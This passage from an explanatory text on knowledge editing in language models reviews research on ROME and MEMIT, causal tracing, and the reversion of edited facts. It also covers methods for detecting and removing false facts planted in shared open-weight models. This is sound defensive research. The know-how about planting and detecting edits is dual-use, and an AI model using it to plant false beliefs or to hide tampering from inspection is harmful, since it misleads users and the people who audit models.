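Changing a layer's weights may change the answer even if the fact wasn't stored there. Meng and colleagues based their argument for storage on more than a changed answer. They tried ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL and found that edits carried over best to new wordings when made in the middle layers, at the subject's last token. Causal tracing had pointed to roughly the same place, so they took the match as confirmation that the MLPs there store facts.

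That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared the two methods fact by fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used causal tracing to measure how far each layer's MLP states could restore each one. They then used ROME to replace every fact with a false one at each of nine layers, and scored the edits:

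rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

Here P is the probability of the false answer. If edits worked best where the model stored the fact, layers with larger tracing effects should have had higher scores. Instead, the correlation between tracing effect and score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

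This result partly reflects how well ROME works. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for the tracing effect to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, with GPT-2 XL, and when they scored edits on new wordings. They also tried tasks that seem more likely to depend on where a fact is stored, such as erasing it or making the model more confident in it. Across all tasks and methods, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

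Causal tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, but edits within that range could change the answers. The residual stream helps explain this, because one layer can add enough to it in favour of "Rome" to outweigh "Paris", whichever layers contributed to "Paris".

Hase and colleagues point out that causal tracing shows which internal states carry a fact during a run, not where to edit it, so their result doesn't refute causal tracing. It does mean that a successful edit can't confirm where the fact is stored. If, for example, edits succeeded 99% of the time at a layer that stores the fact and 96% of the time at a layer that doesn't, a success would multiply the odds that the layer stores the fact by only 1.03.

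### Correcting an answer does not reveal old knowledge

Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital, and a tester uses ROME to make it answer "Canberra". The correction doesn't show whether the model had already stored the right answer, because the tester supplied "Canberra" when searching for v*. The same procedure would work for almost any city. Meng and colleagues used ROME to insert false statements that the models would not have met in training, and nearly all of the edits succeeded. Activation patching has the same problem when the source run already contains the answer.

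How easily an edit succeeds might reveal slightly more. Meng and colleagues note that editing tests are too easy when the model already assigns the new answer a high probability. But a tester can read that probability from the output without editing anything.

The corrected model may not have learned the fact in full. ROME's edits work in one direction, so a model that now answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital may still give the wrong answer when asked which country Canberra is the capital of.

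### Is the old answer still there?

An edit could destroy the old fact or leave it in place and override it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, investigated this by looking for weights that many different edits depend on. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix, in which each zero switches off one weight. For ROME, they trained a single mask per model on 3,000 separate edits. The training rewarded masks that made the original answer more probable than the planted one, switched off few weights and kept the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model.

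They then applied each mask to edits of facts that they had not used in training:

| Model and editing method | Weights switched off | Original answer more probable than planted one | Top prediction same as before the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ROME | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ROME | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
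| Llama-3.2-3B, MEMIT | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The last column is the better evidence, because a mask can move the original answer ahead of the planted one just by weakening the planted one. Without a mask, the edited models' top predictions matched the original ones at most 14% of the time.

The same mask restored hundreds of different answers, so it can't have supplied them. The ROME masks also worked on ten relations that weren't in the training facts, putting the original answer ahead of the planted one in 77% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 59% for Llama, so they probably weren't just favouring answers common in training. These results are good evidence that the edits usually suppress the old answer and leave the model able to produce it. They don't show that the old fact was in the edited matrix, because the answer could come from the other layers, which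 ROME leaves unchanged.

Holmov and colleagues suggest that the edit adds an exaggerated signal, which later attention layers then amplify. Using the logit lens on GPT-2 XL, they found that the MLP targeted by ROME added 0.13 to the original answer's logit before the edit and 4.55 to the planted answer's logit after it. Later attention layers also contributed far more than before, while later MLPs changed little. The mask removed most of the excess. They call the effect "overattention", but they measured how much attention layers add to the answer's logit, so the heads may be passing on a stronger signal without attending more to the subject.

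When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask in place while making new ROME edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Most edits therefore seem to depend on the masked weights, though more than a third worked without them. Switching off an equal number of random weights would be a useful control.

### When an edited model returns to its old answer

The old answer can also return without any further change to the weights. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, for example, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited Llama-3-8B to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US president. The model gave the new answer to a plain prompt but went back to Biden when the prompt began "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" They call this "superficial editing".

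They tested three kinds of opening: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question like the one about Biden. After ROME edits, Llama returned to the old answer in 55%, 62% and 38% of cases, respectively. After edits with AlphaEdit, a newer method, the figures were 73%, 68% and 35%.

These rates do not apply to edits in general, because Xie and colleagues kept only facts for which at least one of three editing methods had already produced a reversion. They checked that the models knew the facts before editing. But all three openings contain the old answer, and mentioning an answer can push a model towards it. If a tester edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and then opened the prompt with "Paris, Paris, Paris", the model might copy the word. The tester could measure how much of the effect comes from copying by repeating "London" instead.

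To find out what the openings change inside the model, Xie and colleagues copied states from prompts with an opening into the same prompts without one. In early layers, copying the state at the subject's last token made the new answer less likely, but the old answer still ranked below it. The opening therefore seemed to weaken the planted fact without restoring the old one.

The old answer took over in later layers, at the last token of the prompt, where certain attention heads added it. Xie and colleagues switched off the heads whose output most favoured the old answer in three models, each edited with ROME and MEMIT. The old answer's probability fell by 16 to 25 percentage points from a starting level of 55 to 58%, while the new answer's rose by only 3 to 14 points. These heads contribute to the reversion but don't fully explain it. The experiment also can't show whether they retrieve the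 old answer from what the model stores about the subject or copy it from the opening.

### Did somebody plant the wrong answer?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, edit it and share the result, so a false answer may come from an edit. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) describes a classifier for detecting edited facts from the model's last-layer activations and its 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. The researchers trained it on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts at a time and measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged facts that were edited with the share of edited facts that the classifier caught. Random flagging scored about 50%.

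The classifier's F1 score reached 98% for ROME edits in GPT-J, but was between 74% and 89% for MEMIT across two models and two sets of facts. For MEND, which uses a separate network to choose the weight changes, it was as low as 54%. The classifier also worked on fine-tuned versions of the models it was trained on, which helps a tester who has no known edits in the suspect model. But the researchers assumed that the tester knows which editing method was used.

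ROME's edits are probably easy to detect because they make the planted answer unusually probable. In Holmov and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 4.5% and the planted ones 87%. An ordinary wrong association can also produce a very confident error, so a tester should check how often the classifier flags confident errors that nobody planted.

Even an accurate classifier can mislead if edits are rare. In its best result, 98.6% of the facts it flagged as edited were in fact edits. If half of the test facts were edits, as in training, a flag multiplies the odds of an edit by about 70. But if only one in 1,000 of the answers a tester checks comes from an edit, a flag raises that probability to about 7%.

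In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed that a tester can sometimes recover the planted answer from the weights without knowing which question it belongs to. They made 600 edits to each model, then trained one of its layers so that the model would output the planted answer when they inserted an edited matrix and gave it a fixed, meaningless input. On new ROME edits, this worked 91 to 99% of the time across four models, and nearly as well for kinds of facts left out of this training.

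If the method returned "Sydney", the tester would have good reason to suspect an edit, but would still need separate evidence that one exists. The model learns in training to name an answer for every matrix, so it might name one for an unedited matrix too.

A planted answer may also appear only after further training. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to make a model say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English instead of French. The edited model answered "United States" at first, then switched to "English" after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that other edits had interfered with this one and that fine-tuning removed the interference. A tester who compared the model before and after fine-tuning could wrongly blame the fine-tuning data for the error.

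### Removing an edit without supplying the answer

Youssef and colleagues also found a way to undo edits without the original weights or any information about the edited fact. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each σ gives the size of a piece, and the vectors u and v give its direction. An edit strong enough to override a fact should show up in the largest pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece of the edited matrix pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's change, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama-3-8B the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit seemed to be spread over several pieces.

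Youssef and colleagues therefore removed up to 15 of the largest pieces and checked whether the model's next token matched the one it had produced before the edit. The best results for ROME were:

| Model | Pieces removed | Same output as before the edit | Planted answer remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

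The same operation can help to show whether a matrix contains an edit. As Youssef and colleagues removed more pieces, GPT-J's continuations of unrelated texts changed more often if they had edited the matrix. GPT-J produced an average of 2.46 different continuations per text with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. The gap was smaller for Llama-3-8B, which averaged 1.84 with edited weights and 1.36 with unedited ones.

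Removing a planted answer is easier than recovering the old one. GPT-J gave neither answer in about 18% of cases. Llama-3-8B originally gave the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship as Canadian. After an edit changed it to Belgian, removing the largest pieces made the model answer "the United States". Cheng and colleagues saw something similar when fine-tuning erased edits. One model had said that Laurent Cars worked in Paris, an edit changed this to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". So if the right answer doesn't return, that is weak evidence that the model never knew it.

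If removing the largest pieces of a matrix brings back the right answer, that is much stronger evidence of knowledge than a right answer inserted with ROME. The removal adds no information about Australia, so if "Canberra" comes back, the remaining weights must contain the fact, or at least enough to guess it.

In all these experiments, the researchers had made the edit themselves. Ordinary training could spread a false link between Australia and Sydney over many layers, in which case removing a few large pieces from one matrix would be much less likely to bring back "Canberra".
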